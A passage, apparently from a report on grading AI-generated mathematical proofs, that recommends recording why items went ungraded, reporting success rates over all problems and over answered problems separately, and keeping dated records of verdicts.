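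If an evaluator had used only one of these experts, its list of ungraded items would have depended heavily on which one it chose. It should therefore ask graders why they left an item ungraded, such as because evidence was missing or because they knew too little about the method. Another specialist may be able to grade the item if the first grader lacked knowledge, but not if the evidence is missing.

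Evaluators should also count ungraded work separately from work the system never produced. ProofCouncil gave no answer to one problem in First Proof's second round because of repeated technical failures. Its answers to six problems passed, which is 60 per cent of all ten problems or 67 per cent of the nine it answered. The first figure measures how often the system delivered a good answer, and the second measures how good its answers were. An evaluator can report both and explain why they differ.

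For each ungraded output, the report should state who tried to judge it, why they couldn't, and what other checks it passed. If a model grader passed it, the report should list that verdict separately from the human grades. The evaluator should date each entry and update it when someone reaches a verdict or changes one, as happened with OpenAI's second problem.
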